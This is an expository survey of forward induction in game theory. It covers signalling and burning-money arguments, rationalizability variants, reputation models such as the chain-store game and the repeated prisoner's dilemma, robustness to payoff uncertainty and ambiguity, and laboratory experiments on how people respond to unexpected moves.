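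Bob could hope for 4 only if he thought Ann would irrationally choose 0 over 3 at the last move. When he continues, Ann can no longer believe both that he is rational and that he trusts her to be rational. She keeps the first belief and gives up the second. Under the general rule, which Battigalli called the best rationalization principle, after every move players attribute to their opponents the highest degree of strategic sophistication consistent with what they have seen.

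The same rule justifies Ann's decision to stop in the previous section's centipede game. After Bob's first move, she gives up the belief that he expected her to stop but still believes he is rational, so the backward induction paradox does not arise.

Battigalli first proved in 1997 that the outcomes of backward and forward induction coincide. *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) explains why in terms of the order of elimination. If an analyst repeatedly removes strategies that are not optimal under any belief still allowed, the order of removal does not affect which outcomes are left at the end. In terms of outcomes, backward induction is one such sequence of removals, stopped early. Finishing the sequence can only narrow the outcomes, so if backward induction leaves just one, forward induction must leave the same one.

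The argument also applies to games with simultaneous moves, but backward induction may leave several outcomes possible in those games. In the running example, forward induction selects Down/Right from these.

### Burning money

Bob may not need an outside option. In 1992, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel studied games in which a player can first publicly destroy some of their own money. Suppose Bob has no Out, but can burn 2 before he and Ann play the simultaneous game. Burning does not change Ann's payoffs or the moves available to either player afterward.

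If Bob burns the money and plays Left, he gets at most −1. Keeping the money and playing Left would give him at least 0, so burning followed by Left is irrational. Burning followed by Right could give him 4 − 2 = 2, which is worth trying if he expects Ann to play Up when he does not burn. Ann therefore takes burning as a sign that Bob will play Right, and she plays Down.

Bob now knows that he can get 2 by burning money. If he keeps it and plays Left, he gets at most 1, so this too is irrational if he understands how Ann would respond to burning. When Ann sees that he has not burned money, she infers that he expects more than 2, which he can get only by playing Right, so she plays Down. Bob keeps his money, plays Right and gets 4. The option to burn money leads to this outcome even though he doesn't use it.

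Ann can draw the inference from not burning only if she believes that Bob is rational and has worked out how she would respond to burning. Robert Stalnaker proposed a simpler procedure in which players only believe that their opponents are rational for as long as the evidence permits. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that it does not select this outcome.

This reasoning is demanding because Ann has to draw a conclusion about Bob from the fact that he did not do something wasteful, and Bob has to be confident that she will.

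### The intuitive criterion

In a signalling game, a sender with private information makes a move, and a responder sees it and reacts. An unexpected move may reveal the sender's payoff type. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, forward-induction refinements are less common than backward-induction ones but are important in signalling games.

In the standard example, from Cho and Kreps (1987), the sender is "surly" with probability 0.9 and a "wimp" with probability 0.1. The sender chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and the responder then decides whether to start a fight. The surly type prefers beer and the wimp prefers quiche. The sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight. The responder gets 1 for fighting a wimp or leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise.

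In one equilibrium, both types have beer. In another, both have quiche, because the responder would take beer as the mark of a wimp and fight. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion tests such equilibria as follows:

1. Choose a message that nobody sends in the equilibrium.
2. Set aside every type that would get less from this message than in equilibrium, however the responder might reasonably reply.
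3. Find the responder's best replies to beliefs that include only the remaining types. If no types remain, allow beliefs about all of them.
4. Reject the equilibrium if some type would gain by sending the message under all of these replies.

In the quiche equilibrium, a wimp gets 3 and could get at most 2 by switching to beer, while a surly sender gets 2 and could get 3. The responder should therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and not fight. The surly type then switches to beer, so the equilibrium fails. The beer equilibrium passes because only a wimp could gain by switching to quiche, so the responder would fight anyone who had it.

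Battigalli and Siniscalchi show which beliefs this test relies on. The responder initially expects the equilibrium outcome. The responder also strongly believes that the sender is rational, expects the same outcome and thinks the responder is rational. In a complete type structure, an equilibrium outcome passes the test exactly when it is consistent with these assumptions and with a sender who anticipates how such a responder will react.

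Cho and Kreps acknowledged that their test depends on everyone knowing the proposed equilibrium and treating a deviation as a deliberate attempt to break it. In *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information* (2013), Battigalli and Prestipino reach the beer outcome without first proposing an equilibrium. They assume that both players know the probabilities of the two types, and that the sender's expectations about the responder do not depend on the sender's own type.

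A sender gives up the preferred breakfast only to make a fight less likely. A plan to have quiche if surly and beer if a wimp cannot be rational, because both types would be giving up their preferred breakfast, and the two breakfasts cannot each be safer than the other. Once the responder rules out that plan, they must give the surly type a probability between 0.9 and 1 after seeing beer, so they do not fight. A surly sender therefore has beer, which is both preferred and safe. Only a wimp could still choose quiche, so the responder would fight after seeing it. A wimp gets 2 from beer and 1 from quiche, and so also has beer.

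### When a convention blocks the inference

In all these arguments, players can consider any explanation of a move, but people who share a history may rule some out. Battigalli and Friedenberg imagine that Ann and Bob live in a society with a "lady's choice" convention, where everyone thinks that a woman who gets to move in a game like theirs will try for her best payoff. For Ann, that means playing Up in the hope of getting 4. The convention is transparent, which means that at every point in the game, Bob expects Ann to play Up, Ann believes that he expects it, Bob believes that she believes this, and so on.

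Bob's only rational choice is now Out, since he could get at most 1 by entering. If he enters anyway, Ann cannot explain it by supposing that he expected her to play Down, because the convention excludes that belief. She has to conclude that he is irrational, and strong belief in his rationality no longer restricts what she expects him to do next. She may expect Left and play Up, or expect Right and play Down. Both players satisfy common strong belief in rationality, Bob stays out, and entering would not signal that he will play Right.

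Allowing more beliefs can therefore rule out an outcome. Out is consistent with forward induction under the convention, but not if the players can hold any beliefs. The new types of Bob include some who would rationally enter and play Right, so Ann must explain entry that way.

### Extensive-form best response sets

An analyst may not know which beliefs a group's history has excluded. Battigalli and Friedenberg therefore identify every prediction that forward induction could make under some type structure. They call these predictions extensive-form best response sets. Each consists of a set of strategies for Ann and a set for Bob. For every strategy in Ann's set, there must be a conditional probability system such that:

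- the strategy is optimal at every point it allows play to reach
- the system strongly believes Bob's set
- every other strategy that is optimal under the same system is also in Ann's set.

The same must hold for Bob. The last condition is needed because the theory restricts players' beliefs but not their choice between equally good strategies. If Ann's beliefs are consistent with common strong belief in rationality, then every strategy that is optimal under those beliefs is also consistent with it.

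In any type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality form one of these sets. Conversely, every non-empty set of this kind is the prediction for some type structure. The running game has three:

| Ann | Bob | Context that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Down | In-Right | Any belief is possible |
| Up, Down | Out | The lady's choice convention |
| Up | Out | The same convention, and Ann always expects Left after entry |

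Some predictions hold in every context. In the centipede game, the first player stops at once, and in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, both players defect in every round.

Other games are less predictable, even with perfect information. In one of Battigalli and Friedenberg's examples, Ann and Bob both get 3 if each of them keeps going, and both get 2 if Ann stops at once. Backward induction leads to 3 each. But suppose it is transparent that Ann expects Bob to stop if she continues. Her only rational choice is then to stop at once. If she continues anyway, Bob must conclude that she is irrational. He may then expect her to choose badly at her next move too, and stop to protect himself. In that case Ann's expectation is correct, so she stops at once and both get 2. The agreement between forward and backward induction in games of perfect information therefore also depends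 on which beliefs the players consider possible.

As with Carol in the centipede game, the result changes if a third player makes the last move in Ann's place and Bob judges the two separately. Bob then continues, and everyone follows backward induction.

### Directed rationalizability

Directed rationalizability, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi developed, builds the context into the elimination procedure. The analyst specifies which beliefs each player may hold about the other's strategy, then runs extensive-form rationalizability using only those beliefs. Under lady's choice, Bob must believe that Ann plays Up, while Ann may hold any belief. The first round removes In-Left and In-Right, and later rounds remove nothing. Running the procedure once for each possible restriction produces exactly the extensive-form best response sets.

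For a given restriction, Battigalli and Prestipino prove that the procedure yields the strategies consistent with three assumptions: the players are rational, the restriction is transparent, and there is common strong belief in both. The predicted behaviour is the same if the restriction merely holds and there is common strong belief in it and in the players' rationality.

A context can also restrict what Ann thinks Bob believes, and the procedure does not account for this. Battigalli and Friedenberg give an example based on burning money. Nothing limits what either player may expect the other to do, but if Bob does not burn, Ann always thinks that he expects Up. A rational Bob would then play Left, so Ann plays Up. If he burns, she still infers that he will play Right, so she plays Down. Bob gets 1 by keeping his money and 2 by burning it, so this time he burns it. Because there is no restriction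 on what the players expect each other to do, directed rationalizability predicts that he keeps his money and gets 4.

### Which belief to give up first

When Bob enters under the lady's choice convention, Ann cannot believe both that he is rational and that he expected Up. Battigalli and Friedenberg assume she stops believing that he is rational. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, considers what happens if she instead stops believing that he expected Up.

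In his example, Ann can try to bribe Bob, a public official. If she does not, both get 0. If she does and Bob reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3. Suppose Bob expects Ann to believe that he would report her. If she believes this and is rational, she does not offer a bribe. If she offers one anyway, Bob has to make sense of a move he did not expect.

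If he still believes that Ann expected him to report her, he must conclude that she is irrational. She might then go to the prosecutor, so he reports her, as she expected. If he instead still believes that she is rational, he concludes that she did not expect him to report her. He expects her to carry out the plan, so he accepts. Ann can work this out in advance, so she cannot keep believing that he would report her.

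When the convention conflicts with rationality, players keep the convention under directed rationalizability and give it up under Catonini's alternative, selective rationalizability. In the running game, selective rationalizability leaves no strategies under the lady's choice convention. Ann would read entry as a sign that Bob did not expect Up, and she would play Down, so Bob could not reasonably expect Up.

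Catonini thinks the right priority depends on where the shared expectation comes from. If a social convention has always held in similar situations, an observer may well think irrationality is the more likely explanation for an unexpected move. But if Bob has only announced that he reports bribes, Ann may not have taken him seriously. Catonini expects the same of non-binding agreements. The payoffs are the same in both cases and everyone knows them, so the cases differ only in the strength of a belief.

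The priority does not always matter. Catonini proves that both procedures predict the same outcomes when the shared belief specifies only the path of play, not what would happen after a deviation. Such a belief also cannot introduce an outcome that extensive-form rationalizability excludes. In the running game, suppose Ann and Bob agree only that Bob will take Out. If he enters, Ann can still explain it as a plan to play Right, so she plays Down. Bob foresees this and enters, so the agreement fails under either procedure. The lady's choice convention can keep Bob out only because it also covers how Ann would respond to entry.

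Catonini extends the idea to several beliefs, ranked by how readily players give them up. In his example, a third player, Cleo, can choose O or I. After O, Ann and Bob play a coordination game with two equilibria, and Cleo gets 3.6 in one and 4 in the other. After I, Cleo secretly picks one of two games for them to play. She gets between 3.3 and 3.9 in the first game. In the second, she gets 8.1 if Ann and Bob coordinate and 0 if they don't. Ann and Bob would like her to choose O, and they can threaten a response to I that gives her only 3.3 in the first game and 0 in the second. But this response is good for them only if she has picked the first game.

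Suppose Ann and Bob have promised Cleo 4 after O, and she chooses I. If they assume she believed the promise, she cannot have picked the first game, which pays at most 3.9. They infer that she picked the second, and they can no longer carry out their threat. If they had promised her only 3.6, she might have picked the first game in the hope of 3.9, so they could still carry out the threat. The smaller promise therefore keeps Cleo at O, but the larger one does not. This assumes that Ann and Bob would doubt that she believed their threat before they doubted that she believed their promise. Catonini shows that Kohlberg and Mertens's strategic stability also accepts the outcome that pays her 3.6 and rejects the one that pays her 4.

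### Prudent rationalizability

A similar conflict can arise between rationality and caution. A cautious player does not rule out anything the others might do. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues introduced prudent rationalizability in 2021 to combine caution with forward induction, originally for games in which players may discover new actions during play. They defined it by eliminating strategies and left open whether it could also be defined by narrowing the players' beliefs. In 2025 De Vito showed that it could.

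His definition allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Ann can then treat one strategy as infinitely more likely than another without ruling out either. She "c-strongly believes" a hypothesis if she considers every strategy that fits it infinitely more likely than all the strategies that do not, and keeps doing so until the evidence refutes it. In each round, players c-strongly believe all the hypotheses from earlier rounds. When a move refutes the most demanding of these, they fall back on the next most demanding, so the best rationalization principle still applies.

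De Vito proves that the surviving strategies are exactly those left after repeatedly removing every weakly dominated strategy, a procedure called iterated admissibility. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative, possibly mixed, is never worse and is sometimes better. In the running game, this removes In-Left, then Up, then Out, so Bob enters and they play Down/Right as before.

Caution matters if Out pays Bob 4 instead of 2. In-Right pays him 4 if Ann plays Down, so it is as good as Out only if he is certain that she will. Under extensive-form rationalizability he can be certain, so Ann still has a rational explanation for entry and plays Down. A cautious Bob gives Up at least an infinitesimal chance, which makes Out strictly better. A cautious, rational Bob would therefore not enter, so Ann cannot infer Right from his entry.

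De Vito describes this as giving priority to caution. When a move is inconsistent with prudent rationalizability, the other players still believe that whoever made it was cautious, even if they can no longer believe that the player was rational. After Bob enters, Ann may therefore expect either Left or Right, and either Up or Down can be her best reply.

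## Weighing several explanations at once

Ann can consider several explanations of Bob's entry at once by thinking of him as one member of a population in which some players enter by accident and others on purpose. His entry is then evidence about which kind of player Bob is, and Bayes' rule determines how much weight each explanation gets.

### The slip-or-signal calculation

Suppose a share e of all Bobs enter by accident and then play Left, a share d enter on purpose and play Right, and the rest take Out. When Ann sees an entry, her probability for Left is e/(e + d). She does better with Up if this is above 1/5, that is, if e is more than a quarter of d.

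Suppose d is 10%. If e is 2%, the probability of Left is 2/12, or about 0.17. Up is then worth 0.67 to her and Down 0.83, so she plays Down. If e is 3%, the probability is 3/13, or about 0.23. Up is then worth 0.92 and Down 0.77, so she plays Up. One more accident per hundred Bobs changes her choice from Down to Up. She would need to observe many Bobs to detect a difference that small.

Making entry rarer does not help, because only the ratio of e to d matters. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) studies a similar case, in which players may be committed to a fixed way of playing. The probabilities of commitment all shrink to zero, but their ratios stay the same.

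The shares also depend on what Ann does. If she plays Up, the Bobs who enter on purpose get 0 instead of 2. Once they learn this they stay out, d falls, and Up becomes an even better reply. If she plays Down, every Bob who knows this prefers to enter and get 4, so d rises and Down becomes an even better reply. Either habit therefore sustains itself. Ann can use the calculation to choose a reply to a given population, but it doesn't explain how the population came to be that way.

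### The chain-store paradox

Bob makes only one entry decision in the running game. When a player instead acts repeatedly in front of others, even a very rare kind of player can change what everyone does, because ordinary players may gain by being mistaken for it.

Selten's chain-store game shows why this is hard to justify if everyone knows everyone's payoffs. A monopolist has shops in several towns and faces a different potential competitor in each, one after another. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns before deciding whether to enter. The monopolist can respond to entry by acquiescing or by fighting. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analyse a family of such games, of which this is one:

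| What happens in a town | Entrant | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | 1/2 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | −1/2 | −1 |

If the players reason backward from the last town, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights, even with a hundred towns. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the monopolist acquiesces and the competitor enters. A fight in the town before that would therefore change nothing, so the monopolist acquiesces there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. This conflicts with the intuition that the monopolist should fight early entrants to deter later ones, and Selten called it the chain-store paradox.

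Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", a payoff type that gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing. The ordinary monopolist is "weak". In their equilibrium a strong monopolist always fights, so a monopolist that acquiesces once reveals that it is weak, and all later competitors enter. A weak monopolist that acquiesces gets 1 more now than by fighting, but loses the 2 it would have earned in each later town where a reputation for strength would have kept the competitor out.

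This makes it worthwhile for a weak incumbent to imitate a strong one until few towns are left. Suppose the initial probability that the incumbent is strong is 1/10. With n towns left, a competitor stays out if the current probability is above (1/2)ⁿ and enters if it is below.

- With five or more towns left, a weak monopolist would certainly fight, so nobody enters. Nobody learns anything either, and the probability stays at 1/10.
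- With four left, a weak monopolist would fight with probability 7/9. Counting the strong type, the chance of a fight is 0.8, and the competitor still stays out.
- With three left, a weak monopolist would fight with probability only 1/3. The chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so entering is worth 0.1 and the competitor enters.

If the monopolist fights this entrant, the probability that the monopolist is strong rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. The next competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. This gains the monopolist 1 on average, which equals its loss from fighting, so a weak monopolist is willing to randomise between fighting and not fighting.

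The initial doubt can be much smaller. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of strength, competitors stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

The result still depends on how competitors would read an unexpected fight. Suppose there are two towns and the monopolist is strong with probability 2/3. In another sequential equilibrium, the first competitor enters and both types of monopolist acquiesce, because a fight would lead the second competitor to lower that probability to 1/4. Bayes' rule allows this, since nobody expected a fight. Kreps and Wilson find such beliefs implausible. They assume instead that fighting never makes the monopolist look weaker, and prove that the course of play is then unique, apart from borderline cases.

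Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a weak monopolist can deter competitors who all know it is weak, if each is unsure whether the others know. Each competitor then stays out because it expects the monopolist to fight to convince the others that it is strong.

If a single competitor faces the monopolist repeatedly, and may also be a type that always enters, both have a reputation to protect. Two weak players may then fight at a loss for a long time, each hoping the other will give in first. Such reputations depend on memory. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that AI agents running on secure hardware could commit to forgetting earlier offers, which would prevent these reputations from delaying agreement in bargaining.

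### A small chance of a reciprocating player

A similar doubt can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, despite the backward induction argument for defecting in every round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that Ann assigns a small probability r to Bob being a behavioural type who can only play tit-for-tat. This type cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's move from the previous round.

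Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the dilemma and halving the result makes the argument easier to follow without changing the players' incentives. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1/2. Players add up their payoffs without discounting.

1. If it becomes common knowledge that Bob is rational, both players defect from then on and get 0.
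2. After Ann defects, a rational Bob defects too, because cooperating would reveal that he is not the tit-for-tat type.
3. If Ann has been cooperating, she can continue until Bob defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this gives her n against tit-for-tat and at least −1/2 against a rational Bob. She therefore expects at least rn − 1/2. If she defected in the last round, a similar plan gives her at least r(n − 1) − 1.
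4. A rational Bob who plays tit-for-tat himself ends up within 2.5 of whatever Ann gets. He can therefore expect at least r(n − 1) − 3.5.
5. If Bob defects while Ann is cooperating, he gets at most 2 now and 0 afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at least −1/2 now and r(n − 2) − 3.5 afterwards. Cooperating is better when r(n − 2) − 4 is more than 2, or when n is more than 2 + 6/r.

With r at 1/10, a rational Bob therefore imitates tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. Ann learns nothing about him from this, since both kinds of Bob behave alike. Closer to the end, the cooperation he would lose by defecting may no longer outweigh the immediate gain. Kreps and colleagues describe play in the last rounds as very complex and do not work it out in full. But they prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on r and not on the length of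 the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in almost every round.

The limit is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Ann is certain that Bob plays tit-for-tat, when she should defect only in the last round.

Even if Ann knows that Bob is not the tit-for-tat type, he still imitates that type in the hope of deceiving her, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. She acts as if deceived because she also gains from the cooperation. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well.

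### Choosing the types to get the result

Tit-for-tat is a simple rule that won Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. But assuming a different type of player would have led to a different outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* how much freedom theorists have to change the outcome by choosing the type.

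Suppose a pattern of play gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single round does. Suppose also that each player has a small probability of being "crazy", meaning that they follow the pattern until somebody departs from it and then play that equilibrium in every later round. A rational player who departs gains for one round and then gets only the equilibrium payoff. If enough rounds are left, even a small chance that the others are crazy makes it better to follow the pattern.

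In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob could repeat a three-round pattern in which both cooperate for two rounds and Bob alone defects in the third. With the original payoffs, Ann averages 2 per round and Bob 11/3. Both do better than the 1 from constant defection, so a suitable pair of crazy types can sustain the pattern until near the end. Other types could sustain equal shares, or a pattern that favours Ann.

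Fudenberg and Maskin go further for two-player games. With more elaborate crazy types, they can support approximately any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other could force on them. The probability of craziness can be arbitrarily small if the game is long enough. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar range of outcomes without crazy types, by assuming that the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

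Reputation models therefore make a definite prediction only if there are independent reasons for including the player types they assume. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that such reasons may exist, and that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking what kind of irrationality it requires.

Allowing only doubts about payoffs in a single round, to narrow the choice, weakens the case for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Kreps and colleagues find that both players defect throughout if only one player's payoffs are in doubt. If each thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it, long cooperation is possible, but so is constant defection.

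Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that this restriction excludes much less if players can also be unsure of their own payoffs. For any fixed plan, including tit-for-tat, they construct a rational type for whom that plan is the only reasonable one, given the type's beliefs about the single-round payoffs. They also show that reputation has no effect, however long the game lasts, if the single round can be solved by eliminating dominated strategies and everyone knows that its payoffs are very close to the original ones.

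### Predictions that survive small doubts about payoffs

Reputation models keep a small doubt about players' payoffs constant and make the game longer. Some theorists have instead let that doubt shrink to zero in a fixed game, to see which predictions still hold when players are almost certain of one another's payoffs.

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, found that small doubts can make even an empty threat effective. Their construction can be applied to the shopkeeper who threatens a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. Suppose there is a tiny chance that circumstances are unusual, so that the shopkeeper would gain from the war and the rival would profit from opening despite it. Only the rival knows whether this is so. If the rival opens only in the unusual case, the shopkeeper will infer from an opening that the war is worthwhile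 and will start it. In the normal case, this threat keeps the rival out.

With doubts of this kind, every Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises is the limit of equilibria that pass all the standard refinements, because in them each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others'. The argument requires the rival to know more about the shopkeeper's profits than the shopkeeper does. If each player's private information concerns only that player's own payoffs and is independent of the others' information, fewer equilibria survive, though some that are not subgame perfect still do.

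Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, use a more demanding test. An outcome is robust if every game with sufficiently small doubts has an equilibrium with nearly the same outcome. Their example is the running game with the larger payoff after entry set to 3 instead of 4, and they find that taking the outside option is not robust in it.

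A small doubt about Bob's payoffs shows this in the running game. Suppose a tiny share of Bobs always want to enter and play Right, and the rest have the usual payoffs. Ordinary Bobs never enter to play Left, so anyone who enters will play Right. Ann therefore plays Down, which makes ordinary Bobs prefer to enter as well. However small the share of unusual Bobs, there is no equilibrium in which most Bobs stay out. Staying out could survive if the unusual Bobs played Left, but a robust outcome has to survive every kind of small doubt. When Ann expects Bob to enter and play Right, a few unusual entrants hardly change her beliefs.

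Takahashi and Tercieux prove that every game has at least one robust outcome, except possibly games with special coincidences among the payoffs. In games of perfect information, the robust outcome is the backward induction outcome. But the plans behind that outcome may not be robust. In one of their examples, Bob can stop, which gives both players 2. If he continues, Ann chooses between giving each player 1 and giving Bob 3 and herself 0. By backward induction, she would give each player 1, so Bob stops.

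Now suppose a tiny share of Bobs always continue, and Ann does better by being generous to them. If ordinary Bobs never continued, Ann would assume that any Bob who did was one of these and be generous, so ordinary Bobs would continue too. In equilibrium, just enough ordinary Bobs continue that a Bob who continues is equally likely to be either kind, and Ann is generous half the time. Almost every Bob still stops, but Ann's plan is very different from before.

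*Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty* (Dekel and Fudenberg, 1990) shows what rationality alone can exclude when players have such doubts and no equilibrium is assumed. Rationality justifies one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In the running game, this removes In-Left and then stops, because Up is then only weakly dominated. Forward induction needs to remove Up at this step, which is unsafe because even a slight chance that Bob's payoffs would lead him to enter and play Left is enough to justify Up.

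These results are consistent because they come from different tests. Dekel and Fudenberg keep a strategy if some small doubt could justify it, while Takahashi and Tercieux reject an outcome if some small doubt could upset it. Up therefore survives Dekel and Fudenberg's test even though the outcome it supports fails Takahashi and Tercieux's.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, consider players who disagree about which payoffs are possible. Even when the disagreement is very slight, concerning only what one player thinks another thinks is possible, a player may have good reasons for a move that an observer cannot explain as rational. Strong belief then places no restriction on what the observer expects next, and the player can take advantage of this. Forward induction predictions are therefore not robust to such disagreements.

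If the players instead agree on a list of possible payoffs long enough that every strategy is best under some of them, they can explain any move as rational. Forward induction then rules out only what initial common belief in rationality already rules out. Backward induction predictions are robust in Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's framework, but they are too weak to select an outcome in the running game.

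### When Ann has no single probability

All these calculations give Ann a definite probability for each explanation. She may not have one, especially for an event she has hardly ever seen. Decision theorists call this situation ambiguity and often represent it with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

Suppose that after Bob enters, Ann can say only that the chance of a slip, and therefore of Left, is between 0.1 and 0.4. This range includes 1/5, the point at which her best reply changes. One cautious rule is to choose whatever has the highest guaranteed expected payoff:

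| Ann's choice | If the chance of a slip is 0.1 | If it is 0.4 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Down | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Up with probability 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If she plays Up with probability p and the chance of a slip is q, her expected payoff is 4pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1 − p + q(5p − 1). At p = 1/5 the last term is zero, so her expected payoff is 0.8 whatever q is. She would expect less with a higher p if slips were rare, or with a lower p if they were common.

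The guarantee holds only before she randomises. Once the random draw selects Up, playing it guarantees her only 0.4, so she has to be willing to stick to the plan. Her caution also affects Bob. If he expects her to play Down four times out of five, entering and playing Right is worth 3.2 to him, more than the 2 from Out. Deliberate entry then becomes more common, so the range she started with may no longer be right.

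### Caution and belief in rationality

Sets of probabilities also help with a logical problem that Larry Samuelson identified in 1992. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019), in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, explain it with a game in which both players move at once:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: T | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Ann: D | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

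For Bob, R is never better than L, and it is worse if Ann plays D. If he is cautious, he does not rule out D, so he plays L. Ann must give R probability zero if she believes that he is rational and cautious, but a positive probability if she is cautious herself, and no single probability can satisfy both requirements.

Earlier work dealt with this by ranking a player's beliefs, much as prudent rationalizability does with infinitesimal probabilities. Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler used such rankings in 2008. They found that, under some technical conditions, players in almost every game could not satisfy all the levels of reasoning at once.

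Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin give Ann an unranked set of beliefs instead. One belief in the set gives positive probability to everything Bob could do, which makes her cautious. Another gives positive probability only to what a rational and cautious Bob could do. Ann is rational if her choice is a best reply to every belief in the set. For example, if one belief gives L probability 1 and another gives it probability 0.9, T is a best reply to both. In every finite game, when the players can hold any beliefs and the same reasoning continues through every level, the remaining strategies are exactly those that survive iterated admissibility.

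A player may have no choice that is best under all of her beliefs, in which case Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin say that she is not rational. Ann is in this position when her beliefs put the chance of a slip anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, since Up is best at one end of the range and Down at the other. The mixture that guarantees her 0.8 does not count as rational either, because it is a best reply only when the chance is exactly 0.2.

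Iterated admissibility selects Down/Right in the running game. Ann has one belief that excludes In-Left, and only Down is best under it. Her cautious belief includes In-Left, and Down is best under that belief only if accidental entries are at most a quarter as common as deliberate ones. If Ann thinks accidental entries are more common than that, she has no rational choice by this definition, so the theory makes no prediction about her.

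## What people do after unexpected moves

Experiments can measure how often players enter by accident or on purpose, and how others respond. In most of these experiments, students play for small sums against anonymous partners, changing partners after each round. The three readings of an unexpected entry make different predictions about the second mover:

- If second movers treat entry as a slip, they should play as they would in the same game without an outside option.
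- If they treat it as a signal, they should concede, meaning that they accept the first mover's preferred equilibrium.
- If they weigh both explanations, they should choose whatever does best against the mix of entrants they expect.

### Turning down an outside option

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had 21 groups of subjects play a game much like the running example. Each subject played 22 rounds, alternating between the two roles. As in the running example, the outside option was worth exactly what a first mover could expect from entering and playing for the better equilibrium against someone who chose by tossing a coin.

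In the last 11 rounds, first movers took the outside option 20% of the time. They entered and played for their preferred equilibrium 78% of the time, and second movers conceded 92% of the time. Without that option, players in both roles held out for their own preferred equilibrium about two-thirds of the time.

Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction, although these figures look like strong support for the signal reading. Offering an option to one player makes the players' positions unequal, and the researchers concluded that this also created a focal point, an outcome people settle on because it stands out. Second movers may have conceded because the game seemed to be about the other player, without considering what that player had given up. The results also don't distinguish the signal reading from the mixed one. About 39 in every 40 entrants were playing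 for their preferred equilibrium, so a second mover who had merely learned this from experience would also concede.

Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, report a harder test of forward induction, which 154 students took in Bonn in 1989 and 1990. The first mover can enter the game or take an outside option that pays the first mover 7 points and the second mover 4. After entry, the players choose between two ways of dividing 12 points, and get nothing if they choose differently. One division gives the first mover 9 and the second mover 3, and the other gives each player 6. A first mover who turns down 7 can only be hoping for 9, so forward induction predicts entry and the 9–3 division. But the even split is the obvious agreement, and a first mover who expects it should take the 7.

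Over 50 rounds, first movers took the option 88% of the time, and fewer than 2% of the games ended in the 9–3 division. First movers who entered proposed that division 57% of the time, but second movers did so only 18% of the time. Almost half of the games after entry ended in disagreement.

Entry still seems to have had some effect. About half of the games, chosen at random, had no outside option. In those games, second movers proposed the 9–3 division only 4% of the time, and 86% of the games ended in an even split. If second movers had treated every entry as an uninformative slip, the option should have made no difference to them. However, the increase from 4% without the option to 18% with it is not statistically significant in the first eight sessions alone, which all followed the same procedure.

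The mixed reading fits the second movers' behaviour best. Proposing the even split is better for them if more than a third of entrants propose it too, and 43% did. The expected payoff from proposing it was 6 × 0.43, or about 2.6 points, compared with 3 × 0.57, or 1.7, for conceding. First movers were also right to stay out, since playing for the 9 would have earned them only 9 × 0.18, or about 1.6 points, on average. Each side's usual choice was a good response to the other's, just as either of Ann's replies can sustain itself. These averages show which beliefs were accurate in Bonn, but not what a second mover ought to believe when first meeting an entrant.

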